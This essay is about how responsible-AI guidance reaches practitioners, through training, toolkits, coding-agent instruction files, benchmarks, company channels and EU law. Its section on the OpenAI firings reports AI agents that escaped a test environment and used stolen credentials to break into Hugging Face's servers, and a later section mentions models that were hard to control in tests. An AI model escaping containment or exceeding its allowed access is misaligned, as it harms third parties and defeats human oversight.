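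The researchers then cut the workshop to two two-hour sessions and ran it twice in early 2023. Participants spent half the time in small groups with a moderator. In the first session they discussed a system that decides who sees housing adverts. Some groups got a handout that presented the system favourably, and others got an unfavourable one. Each group listed the people the system affected and how it could help or harm them, looked for conflicts between those people's interests, and suggested remedies. The second session dealt with software that removes abusive comments. Participants then invented a case based on their own experience, such as a system that sorts insurance claims, and analysed it the same way.

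The two runs had 38 participants: 12 engineers or research scientists, 10 designers, nine project managers, four legal or policy advisers and three content specialists. This is a better mix than most technical courses attract. But the researchers had no inside information about Meta's products, so they used public cases from the same industry. Participants also said repeatedly that they had too little time to explore remedies, the part of the exercise closest to a decision at work.

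Just over half of those at the first session returned for the second, and only 16 of the 38 completed surveys both before and after. Their average rating of their own knowledge rose from 4.84 to 6.94. All of those who answered said they were motivated to use what they had learned, and 77% said their knowledge was very or substantially improved. (That can't be 77% of 16 people, since 12 would be 75% and 13 would be 81%, so some people probably skipped the question.)

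These results mostly show that the people who stayed liked the workshop. The dropouts may have learned less, and people who have just spent four hours on a subject will naturally feel they know more about it. Stoyanovich and colleagues could have tested knowledge more directly by giving participants an unfamiliar case before and after the workshop and having someone mark the answers without knowing when each was written. They had no comparison group and didn't follow up with participants months later, which they name as a question for future work. Nobody knows whether any of the 38 made a different decision at Meta because of the workshop.

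### Checklists, toolkits and harm-finding aids

Guidance built into tools doesn't depend on practitioners attending training, because they come across it while working on a project, such as a company's system for ranking job applications.

A team would use a fairness checklist in its project review meetings. At the design stage, the product manager raises a question from the list, such as "Which groups of applicants could this system treat worse?" She discusses it with the team, writes down an answer and assigns someone to investigate it. At the next review, the team has to report the findings before work can continue. The checklist is useful because it prompts this discussion and because an answer could stop the project. If the manager fills it in alone the day before launch, when nobody is willing to change anything, it won't affect the product.

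Later, when the data scientist has a model to test, she can use a toolkit such as Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. She loads the model's decisions, the correct answers and each applicant's group. She then chooses a fairness metric, and the software calculates it for each group. If the results differ between groups, she looks for a cause, such as too few training examples from one group, then changes the model and runs the test again.

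The practitioner still has to choose the metric that the software calculates. Practitioners who run every metric and report the ones that look good have skipped this step, and because the metrics can disagree, they will nearly always find one that does. Running every metric can also mislead a careful team. If it compares ten metrics across five groups, it makes 50 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a gap by luck, the team should expect two or three false alarms even if there are no real gaps.

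Studies in the review by Deng and colleagues repeatedly found that practitioners also misread or distrusted the output of tools that try to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In finance, human resources and healthcare, the review describes organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. A toolkit makes it easier for such an organisation to produce a result that nobody there can interpret.

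Farsight, a 2024 research prototype, is meant to help earlier, while a developer is still trying out an idea for an AI product by writing prompts. When the developer types a prompt, such as one for summarising job applications, Farsight shows news articles about past incidents with related systems. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, whom it would affect and what could go wrong. The developer can edit and add to these suggestions. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own after using Farsight.

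That result is more useful than a satisfaction score because it shows what people could do without the tool. But it only shows what they know, and people who can list harms may still build the same product. Developers might also misuse a tool like Farsight by treating the generated list as complete, or by pasting it into a review document without reading it, which would make the review look more thorough than it was.

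### Turning a principle into an instruction

Guidance built into a tool helps more when it is worded precisely. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, looked at the instructions that 25 software projects give to AI coding agents and picked out six examples. One project tells the agent to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which could mean many things. Another lists names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and asks the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications but different names get different outcomes.

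An engineer could use the same idea in a release review. Take the principle that an AI system should not discriminate unfairly. For the system that ranks job applications, it might become this:

1. Before each release, take 500 past applications and make four versions of each that differ only in the applicant's name. Choose names that suggest different sexes and ethnic backgrounds.
2. Run all 2,000 versions through the model that is about to ship. Run one version of each application a second time to see how much the results vary by chance.
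3. Calculate the share of applications that the model shortlists for each set of names.
4. If the highest and lowest shares differ by more than two percentage points, and by more than the repeat runs did, stop the release and tell the head of product.
5. Attach the results to the release record. Only the head of product can approve an exception, in writing and with a reason.

An engineer can follow this without any training in ethics, and a colleague can check whether she did. But whoever wrote it had to make decisions the principle leaves open. A gap of two percentage points means 200 people in every 10,000 applicants, and someone has to defend that number. The test also covers only discrimination based on applicants' names. A model that marks people down for a career break or a poor neighbourhood could still pass. The company would need other tests for those, and someone who understands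 the product well enough to think of them.

### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. In theory, a researcher can use one to spread an idea about safety without teaching anyone. For example, a researcher who thinks that chatbots respond badly to people in a mental-health crisis writes several hundred test conversations and asks clinicians which replies would be harmful. If an engineer at an AI company then runs a new model on them and changes it until its poor score improves, the researcher's idea of harm has affected a product, even if the researcher and engineer have never spoken.

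Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of them working in industry at the time and one in academia. The developers hoped that companies would use benchmarks to measure progress and compare models, but often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it.

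Those in industry didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations either. They relied on internal tests, which companies can update constantly, drawn from user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Only one of the five developers regularly updated a published benchmark, and the other four had no plans to. Updating takes time and new data, and there is little reason to do it when a benchmark may have no users.

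Benchmarks also become less reliable once their prompts are public, because AI companies may include the prompts in the training data for their next models. Those models can then score well without being any safer. One developer therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what the right answers are. The developer of a mental-health benchmark held group discussions and several rounds of labelling because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Some of the five saw such disagreement as a fault to fix, but another argued that views of harm differ around the world and that a benchmark should cover them all. An engineer who reads only the final score can't tell which of these views went into it.

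The researchers interviewed only five people, found through their own networks and social media, so the interviews can't show how the industry behaves. The interviewees' benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so the interviews also provide little evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities at frontier labs. And companies may use a benchmark without telling its author. But if even people who build benchmarks don't use published ones at work, it is unwise to assume that publishing one will change what companies do. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect reports of how companies use benchmarks and pass them to the benchmarks' developers.

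### Instruction files for coding agents

AI agents now write much of the code that engineers used to write, so some guidance has to reach the agent as well as the engineer. Many software projects keep a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads before it starts work. A champion can add a security rule to this file once, and colleagues' agents will read it every time, even if those colleagues have never thought about security.

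In October 2026, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*. Zarzycki found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. A typical project had about 800 words of instructions. Most were practical, covering how to format code, build the software and test it. About half of the projects with these files told the agent to check its work before calling it finished.

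Security instructions appeared in 14.8% of the files that Li and Kashiwa (2025) classified in *Agent READMEs*, compared with 75.9% for testing procedures. They collected 2,303 files but classified the instructions in a much smaller sample. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), which covers a similar type of file for the Cursor coding tool, puts security at 4.2%. That is a share of the classified content, not of the files, so the two figures don't conflict.

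Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest study of ethical guidance, *Ethics by Configuration*. They used two language models to classify 40,079 files from 8,893 projects by Australia's eight AI ethics principles, checked samples by hand, and then read 679 of the files closely. They found at least one relevant statement in 39.4% of the files.

| Principle | Share of files | What the most common type of rule asks of the agent |
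|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain its changes and their consequences |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other secrets out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid damage while working, such as destroying earlier work |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the software usable in other languages and regions |
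| Contestability | 1.2% | Report its judgement calls so that people can object |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave people in charge of their own ideas and writing |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Look after the project's community |

These files contain safety and security guidance, but most of it is narrow. Gao and colleagues counted any rule whose content matched a principle, including ordinary good engineering. The "safety" rules usually protected the project from the agent rather than the public from the product. None of the 93 files they read for fairness mentioned discrimination or bias. This omission often matters little, because much open-source software, such as a library that converts dates, makes no decisions about people and doesn't need a bias test. Companies that build recruitment or lending systems may write different files, but they keep most of them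 private.

A rule in a file is worth having only if it changes the code. Andročec (2026) tested this in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. He wrote descriptions of 100 web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each build every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph named specific measures, such as storing passwords in a scrambled form and keeping secrets out of the code. He ran the same security scanners on all 400 applications.

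The scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application when the prompt included the paragraph, with about the same improvement for both agents. Serious problems in the code the agents wrote themselves fell by nearly half. However, the agents also used about twice as many outside software packages, which brought in more serious known flaws. They often added login systems to applications that didn't need user accounts, because the paragraph required secure passwords and sessions whatever the application did.

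This is strong evidence that a short, specific instruction can change what agents produce, although nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the problems the scanners reported. Vaguer instructions have worked less well. In an earlier test that Andročec cites, a general reminder to write secure code helped only some models. He also put his paragraph directly in the prompt, and it might work less well in an instruction file, among hundreds of words about other things.

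Existing code influences coding agents too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write more secure code when the surrounding code already guards against the relevant weakness, even if nobody tells them to copy it. They also copy insecure patterns, and telling them to follow the project's conventions can make this worse. A team with insecure code may therefore need to fix that code as well as write better rules for its agents.

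Gao and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether agents obey the ethical instructions in these files. They recommend enforcing important rules with software controls. A developer can set an agent's permissions so that it can't run a certain command, or add a "hook", a script that runs automatically at a chosen point and can block an action. One project in their sample uses its settings to block a command that had repeatedly destroyed people's work. Such controls are more reliable than written instructions, but they work only for rules that a computer can check, so they can't enforce a ban on unfair treatment.

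Even when an instruction file works, the engineer may learn nothing from it. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions came without a reason. A colleague who doesn't know why a rule exists can't easily tell when it no longer applies or defend it if someone wants to delete it.

### Can anyone deliver a principle?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, reject an assumption behind all these methods, that someone can work out good guidance first and deliver it to practitioners afterwards. They argue that people work out what a principle means while dealing with particular data, users and technical problems, and that their profession and employer affect which problems they recognise as ethical.

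Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems to combat human trafficking. Everyone in this field is committed to a good cause, so indifference can't explain why they act differently. One participant's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Being traced could endanger these users, and an abuser might be looking over their shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Another participant, who searched the dark web and other sources for signs of trafficking, needed to trace people in order to find them and regarded protecting data "at all costs" as a hindrance.

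Telling both of them to "respect privacy" would change nothing, and any more detailed instruction would have to take a side. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a guideline or checklist alone may be too rigid. They also describe several points at which a concern can fail: people may not notice it, may decide something else matters more, may lack the time or authority to act on it, or may build a remedy that nobody maintains. Training and harm-finding aids mainly help people notice concerns.

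Tool-makers can reply that they don't have to invent guidance in isolation. Michael Madaio and three colleagues published a fairness checklist in 2020 that they had designed with 48 practitioners, and Farsight's designers worked with ten people who build AI prototypes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's own interviews include an example of what such collaboration can produce. A team building a tool to help identify exploited workers considered storing photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff liked the idea, but the team left photographs out because it decided they put workers at too much risk. Organisations that adopt the tool benefit from that decision without repeating the argument. When the tool spread to other countries, the team adapted its questions and languages.

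The objection is stronger for some kinds of guidance than for others. Almost any application that stores passwords should scramble them, and Andročec's single paragraph reduced reported problems across a hundred different applications. Do-Ngoc and Carmel would expect guidance that ignores its setting to produce results like the unnecessary login systems. With privacy or fairness, the right choice depends much more on who uses the product and what could happen to them, so a tool can prompt the team to consider the question and supply a test, but someone on the team still has to decide.

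Practitioners need time to make good decisions. The researcher who helped build the screening tool credited the "luxury of time" that came with working at a research institute. Another participant, who was developing a tool to detect forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts for this, and the prototype was never finished.

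## Changing the organisation instead of the individual

Researchers who study technology companies think responsible-AI work often fails, as the forced-labour tool did, for reasons that have little to do with what practitioners believe or know.

Suppose a data scientist is testing a system that ranks job applications. On Monday she finds that it shortlists women less often than equally qualified men. A fix will take three weeks, but the launch is on Friday. Only the head of product can postpone it, her team's bonus depends on the launch, and the last person who held one up got a poor performance review. She would learn nothing useful from a call about AI risk or a course on fairness. She needs time to fix the system, access to someone who can postpone the launch, and confidence that she won't be punished for asking.

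The argument for changing organisations has four premises:

1. Practitioners often recognise a problem and know what to do about it.
2. They often fail to act because they lack time, authority or protection.
3. Messages and training don't provide any of these.
4. Companies can provide them, and practitioners would then act differently.

The other premises need evidence, but the third needs little testing, because a course can't move a deadline or change who approves a launch unless the person taking it makes those decisions.

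### Time, authority and protection

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is a detailed early account of the obstacles practitioners face. In late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, the researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. All 26 did responsible-AI work that directly affected products, and the researchers found many of them through other interviewees. The interviews can therefore show what stops willing practitioners, but they can't be used to estimate how many practitioners are willing.

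Eleven of the 26 did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews, and most interviewees said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go live.

Most of the companies acted only under outside pressure, often from the press. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several senior interviewees said people listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who had seen ethical problems said more senior people made the decisions and didn't welcome scrutiny.

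Metcalf, Moss and boyd described similar pressures in a 2019 study of "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics inside technology companies. According to Deng and colleagues, that study found that companies told practitioners to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for harmful bias. Ethics owners are in an awkward position because they have to change a company while building a career in it.

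In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues found that the AI ethics workers they studied had little formal support, so they relied on personal influence to argue for changes that competed with product targets. This often put them at high personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Some of Rakova's interviewees also described stress, and some had left their employers within about a year, though they may have left for other reasons.

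Most of these earlier findings come from people who had chosen to promote ethics at work, so a newer survey gives a better idea of how common the lack of authority is. *Who Speaks for Ethics* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, 14% of them data scientists. Most of the questions about influence went only to the 123 who had noticed ethical issues in their employer's software. Of these, 61% felt their opinions on such issues had been valued. A quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 27% of those who answered a further question said sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product.

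Most of these practitioners therefore had some influence, more than the interviews would suggest. But "intervening" could mean anything from correcting unreadable text to stopping the sale of personal data. The respondents were also paid members of an online panel who were judging their own influence, and few worked mainly on AI.

In the survey, women were more likely than men to feel valued, and Black respondents more likely than white ones, which seems to conflict with Ali and colleagues' finding about marginalised groups. The two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, each over a quarter of respondents, so the differences may come from the countries or companies they worked in.

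How much authority someone needs depends on the concern. An engineer can often make a page work with a screen reader without asking anyone. Olson and colleagues contrast their survey with an earlier one, in which Widder and colleagues asked ethics advocates in software about concerns such as military uses and surveillance. For concerns like these, the question is often whether the company should build the product at all, and an engineer who disagrees can do little except argue, refuse the work or leave. These options are harder for people short of money. In the 2025 survey, 38% of those asked said their employer had wanted them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

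Newer evidence also supports the claim about time. Of the 22 people in the survey whose employers put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethics. This is a tiny sample, and more than half of all respondents said their employers put quality first. Studies of AI work from 2024 and 2025 in the review by Deng and colleagues found the same problem. Responsible-AI teams still had far fewer staff than teams building models, although more companies had created dedicated roles. Startups were usually worse off than large companies because they were struggling to survive and had no specialist team.

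### Practitioners also lack knowledge

People who favour training can reply that the data scientist in the example is unusual because she knows how to find and fix the bias. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 report a lack of this expertise among practitioners, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible-AI work low priority, so at least 81 must report both.

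These counts can't show which obstacle stops practitioners first, because they record how many papers mention an obstacle, not how many projects it stopped. A paper adds one to the count whether one interviewee complained about training or all of them did. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame their employer than to admit that they didn't understand a test.

Even a perfect count of projects wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that 100 teams ought to test their products for bias, that 80 of them lack the time and that 80 lack the skill. The overlap could be large or small:

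| | Smaller overlap | Larger overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that lack both time and skill | 60 | 80 |
| Teams that lack only time | 20 | 0 |
| Teams that lack only skill | 20 | 0 |
| Teams that lack neither | 0 | 20 |
| Extra teams able to test after training alone | 20 | 0 |
| Extra teams able to test after getting time alone | 20 | 0 |
| Extra teams able to test after getting both | 100 | 80 |

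The two columns have the same totals for each obstacle, but training alone helps 20 teams in the first and none in the second. A researcher who tried either training or extra time alone in the second case would conclude that it doesn't work.

The obstacles can also cause each other. A company that gives this work low priority won't pay for good training, and a team that can't explain what a bias test might find will struggle to get time for it. Most of Rakova's interviewees had some trouble explaining the impact of their work, and many product teams wanted that impact expressed in clicks or new customers. Better knowledge might have helped the interviewees win more support.

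An experiment could separate the effects of training from those of extra time. A large company could randomly assign some teams to training, some to two protected weeks for testing, some to both and some to neither, then compare what the teams changed before launch. Until someone does this, the first premise seems half true, because practitioners are now often aware of the problems but many would not know what to do with the extra time.

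### Channels inside the company

Companies can give employees several ways to turn a concern into a decision. Each depends on something that only management can provide.

In a champion network, one person in each product team looks out for responsible-AI problems, and a central team trains these champions and helps with hard cases. The champion knows the product and is present when colleagues make small decisions that never reach a committee. Olson and colleagues cite research on "privacy champions", who have a similar role and thought that code reviews and practical training did more for privacy than onboarding training. Managers have to give champions hours for the work and count it in their performance reviews. Otherwise the network depends on unpaid volunteers, like the 11 in Rakova's study, and stops working when they get busy or leave.

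A review board examines products before launch, and its members usually come from several departments, such as engineering, law and policy. A few of the companies in Rakova's study had one in 2019, and Deng and colleagues describe steering committees and oversight boards as part of a more recent move towards formal governance. A board needs to see a product while the team can still change it, and the launch has to depend on the board's approval, because otherwise the board can only give advice.

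Rakova and colleagues also raised the problem in a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to investors, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. This would give employees authority, but it would be hard to run. One person who misread a test could keep a useful medical product from patients. A more workable rule would let a named executive overrule an objection by giving written reasons and taking responsibility for going ahead.

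An escalation route is for cases where an employee and her manager disagree. The data scientist with the biased ranking system would take her results to a named person outside her management line, who would have to reply before Friday and could postpone the launch while investigating. Management has to give that person real power over launch dates and make sure the bypassed manager can't punish the data scientist in her next review.

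In Olson and colleagues' survey, 19% of those who had noticed ethical issues rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues. People who spoke up more often also reported more influence on the product (a correlation of 0.59). This may be because speaking up works, or because people speak up mainly where managers already listen.

Whistleblowing, usually a last resort, means reporting serious wrongdoing through a protected channel, often to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or journalist. Two 2024 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues recommend an outside route for concerns that internal channels fail to resolve, but it is still unclear how non-profits or journalists could support it. Management has to promise not to retaliate, and confidentiality agreements have to state what employees may disclose and to whom. Several of these measures depend on each other. For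 example, workshop participants pointed out that employees won't speak frankly at a company meeting unless they have whistleblower protection.

New procedures can also make things worse. Some companies in Rakova's study had responsible-AI processes, but the incentives around them were too rigid. Employees got credit for complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed them, and teams struggled to justify responsible-AI research that didn't fit existing targets. A review board won't help much if its members get promoted for releasing products quickly.

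Some evidence suggests that companies can do better. Rakova and colleagues draw on a 2015 study of how companies manage privacy, in which Bamberger and Mulligan recommended getting privacy onto the board's agenda, appointing a senior specialist who works across departments, and building expertise within each business unit. Outside pressure, including from regulators, strengthened such specialists' position.

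Individuals still have to start most of these changes. In a few of the companies Rakova and colleagues studied, champions of responsible AI lobbied senior managers until it became a company-wide priority, which made it easier to get money and set up formal reviews. One employee took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. So the fourth premise has some support, but changing an organisation often begins with persuading someone who has power in it.

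### The firings at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute that followed is partly about what employees may tell outside safety experts.

The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't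 say publicly what each researcher had done. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had been given access to an executive's email for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She said that when she later opened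 a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, since the researchers have an obvious reason to defend themselves and OpenAI has one to deny punishing people for safety work. A company also has good reason to control some information, because details of a security breach could help the next attacker.

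OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the rules were clear. Either the researchers broke rules they should have known, as OpenAI maintains, or they lost their jobs for conduct that had been normal a month earlier. In both cases, other employees would benefit from a written rule on who may share what with an outside evaluator, and the researchers asked OpenAI for one. They also asked it to keep its public commitment to give independent evaluators lasting access to the company.

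The researchers worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. This is plausible, because employees who watch a colleague lose a job over contact with an evaluator will probably be more careful. OpenAI could test this prediction by surveying staff anonymously or by comparing how many concerns employees raised before and after the firings.

### Staff letters and unreleased models

A staff letter lets employees object as a group. Each signatory learns that others agree, and a company can't easily fire several hundred people. But employees can't reveal confidential details in public, so their letters tend to be general. Management has to tolerate public disagreement and respond to it. German employees have a more formal alternative in elected works councils. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found this tradition had helped establish ethical frameworks in companies there.

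Rakova and colleagues mention earlier cases in which employee activism changed technology companies' policies and procedures. The letters of 2026 are harder to assess.

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so the employees were opposing a deal their managers were considering. Only people close to the negotiations could make a good guess at how much the letter changed the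 terms each company finally accepted.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by a larger group on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the number as 1,324. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394.

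The statement quickly won support from senior leaders. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that both companies endorsed it. The statement is a poor test of whether staff can change their managers' minds, because some of the managers signed it too. It was also addressed to the government, so a company could endorse it without delaying anything.

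OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and its chief scientist has proposed limits on AI development across the industry. The statement may have contributed to both, but so may the Hugging Face break-in, which became public in the same month and would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction even without the statement.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared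 that executives would put profit before safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

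Unnamed sources can't show what share of employees hold these views, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees already know about AI risk, and many of them don't have the authority to decide whether a model is released, so in that respect they fit the organisational argument well. But they also lack knowledge that no course could give them, because nobody has found a reliable way to control the most advanced models. Insiders disagree about whether researchers can solve this, so giving employees more authority wouldn't produce an agreed answer.

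Internal channels would matter even more if labs kept their strongest models to themselves. Customers and most outside researchers couldn't test those models, so a lab's own staff, and any evaluators it let in, would have to notice problems and get someone to act on them.

Executives face limits too. *Pacing the Frontier* states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly reports that industry leaders increasingly agree they may need to slow down, but no lab can risk going first. Product companies face a milder form of this pressure. The head of product can give the data scientist her three weeks, but a competitor may launch in the meantime, and no internal procedure can make the competitor run the same test.

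## Letting law, standards and customers carry the message

A law could make that competitor run the same test. If every company that sells recruitment software in the EU has to test it for bias before launch, the head of product does not fall behind competitors by giving the data scientist her three weeks. Advocates of regulation therefore want legislators, standards bodies and large customers to set requirements, which companies have to pass on to their practitioners.

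### The case for requirements

Companies already pay people to find out what regulators, auditors and customers want, but few pay anyone to answer emails from AI safety groups. A compliance officer reads new laws because missing one could lead to a fine, and a sales team reads a customer's questionnaire because a poor answer could lose the contract.

A requirement also applies to people who wouldn't champion the work themselves. An engineer who thinks bias testing is a waste of time still has to do it if the company can't sell the product otherwise. Requirements can give practitioners the time and protection they often lack. A manager who would refuse a volunteer three weeks for such work has to find them when the law requires it, and an employee who objects to a launch can point to the law instead of her conscience.

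Companies do seem to take notice of regulation. In KPMG's survey *Generative AI in the German Economy 2026*, 82% of companies said regulation strongly influences how they deal with AI, though KPMG sells advice on compliance. Practitioners in continental Europe often trace their awareness of responsible AI to data-protection law, and Deng and colleagues found that the Australian government's voluntary AI ethics principles had a similar effect. In another study they reviewed, German practitioners described formal requirements for explainable models that came partly from regulation and partly from clients.

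A law can have an effect before anyone enforces it. A company that expects inspections in two years may hire a specialist and buy testing tools now. Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to use this "signaling power" to get companies to build their capacity for responsible-AI work.

Some companies may respond to a law by putting off AI altogether rather than improving their products, which prevents harm but also any benefit. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), a survey of 604 companies by a German digital trade association, 53% named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI.

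### From legal text to an engineer's task

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 9 requires the provider to test such a system before deployment. Several people have to pass this duty on before it reaches the data scientist. The last three rows of this table are an invented but realistic example.

| Stage | Who writes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Law | EU legislators | Test the system before deployment, against measures and thresholds set in advance |
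| Standard | European standards bodies | Use an accepted method to choose measures, collect test data and record results |
| Company policy | Lawyers and compliance staff | Test every ranking model for gaps between sexes and ethnic groups. A gap above two percentage points needs the head of product's written approval |
| Release gate | The team that runs the company's release software | Block the launch until someone attaches a passing result or a signed exception |
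| Task | The data scientist's manager | Run the test on the final model by Wednesday and attach the results |

A legal requirement can reach someone whom no course or call would have reached. A data scientist may never read the Act, but she runs the test it requires because her manager assigned it and the software blocks the model's release until she does.

The law can also let her use data she needs for the test. To compare results across ethnic groups, she may need to know applicants' ethnicity, and EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to those that provide or deploy other AI systems.

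The duty extends beyond the company that makes the software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's risk-management rules into a checklist for providers. It includes questions about the minimum level of AI literacy they expect of employers who will use the system, and about the information they have on any outside model they built on, such as its model card or test results. To answer properly, a provider has to think about the recruiters who will use the system and question the lab that trained the model.

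The duty can weaken at every stage, however. The Act doesn't name a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so a company could set its threshold at 20 points instead of two, pass its own test and document the result. A good standard would make this harder, but the European standards are late. The amending regulation cites their delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. The high-risk duties for recruitment software now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

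### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act is the most direct attempt to teach practitioners by law. It has applied to providers and deployers since 2 February 2025. Its original text required them to do their best to ensure that their staff, and anyone else running AI systems for them, had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty covers companies of every size and in every industry, including those whose staff only use a chatbot.

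The Act didn't define "sufficient". The European Commission advised that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, but it prescribed no course, test or certificate.

In November 2025, nine months after the duty took effect, the Commission proposed replacing the obligation on companies with encouragement (Digital Watch, *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*). The Council, which represents national governments, also favoured a voluntary version, but Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls the compromise a binding "obligation of means", so a company has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result.

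Since July 2026, companies have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but Article 4 now states that they needn't guarantee any individual's level of literacy. According to the amending regulation, the earlier, stricter duty didn't suit every type of company and was a particular burden on small ones. This concern is reasonable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts doesn't need the same training as a bank that uses AI to refuse loans. Companies that deploy high-risk systems still have a separate duty to train the people who operate them.

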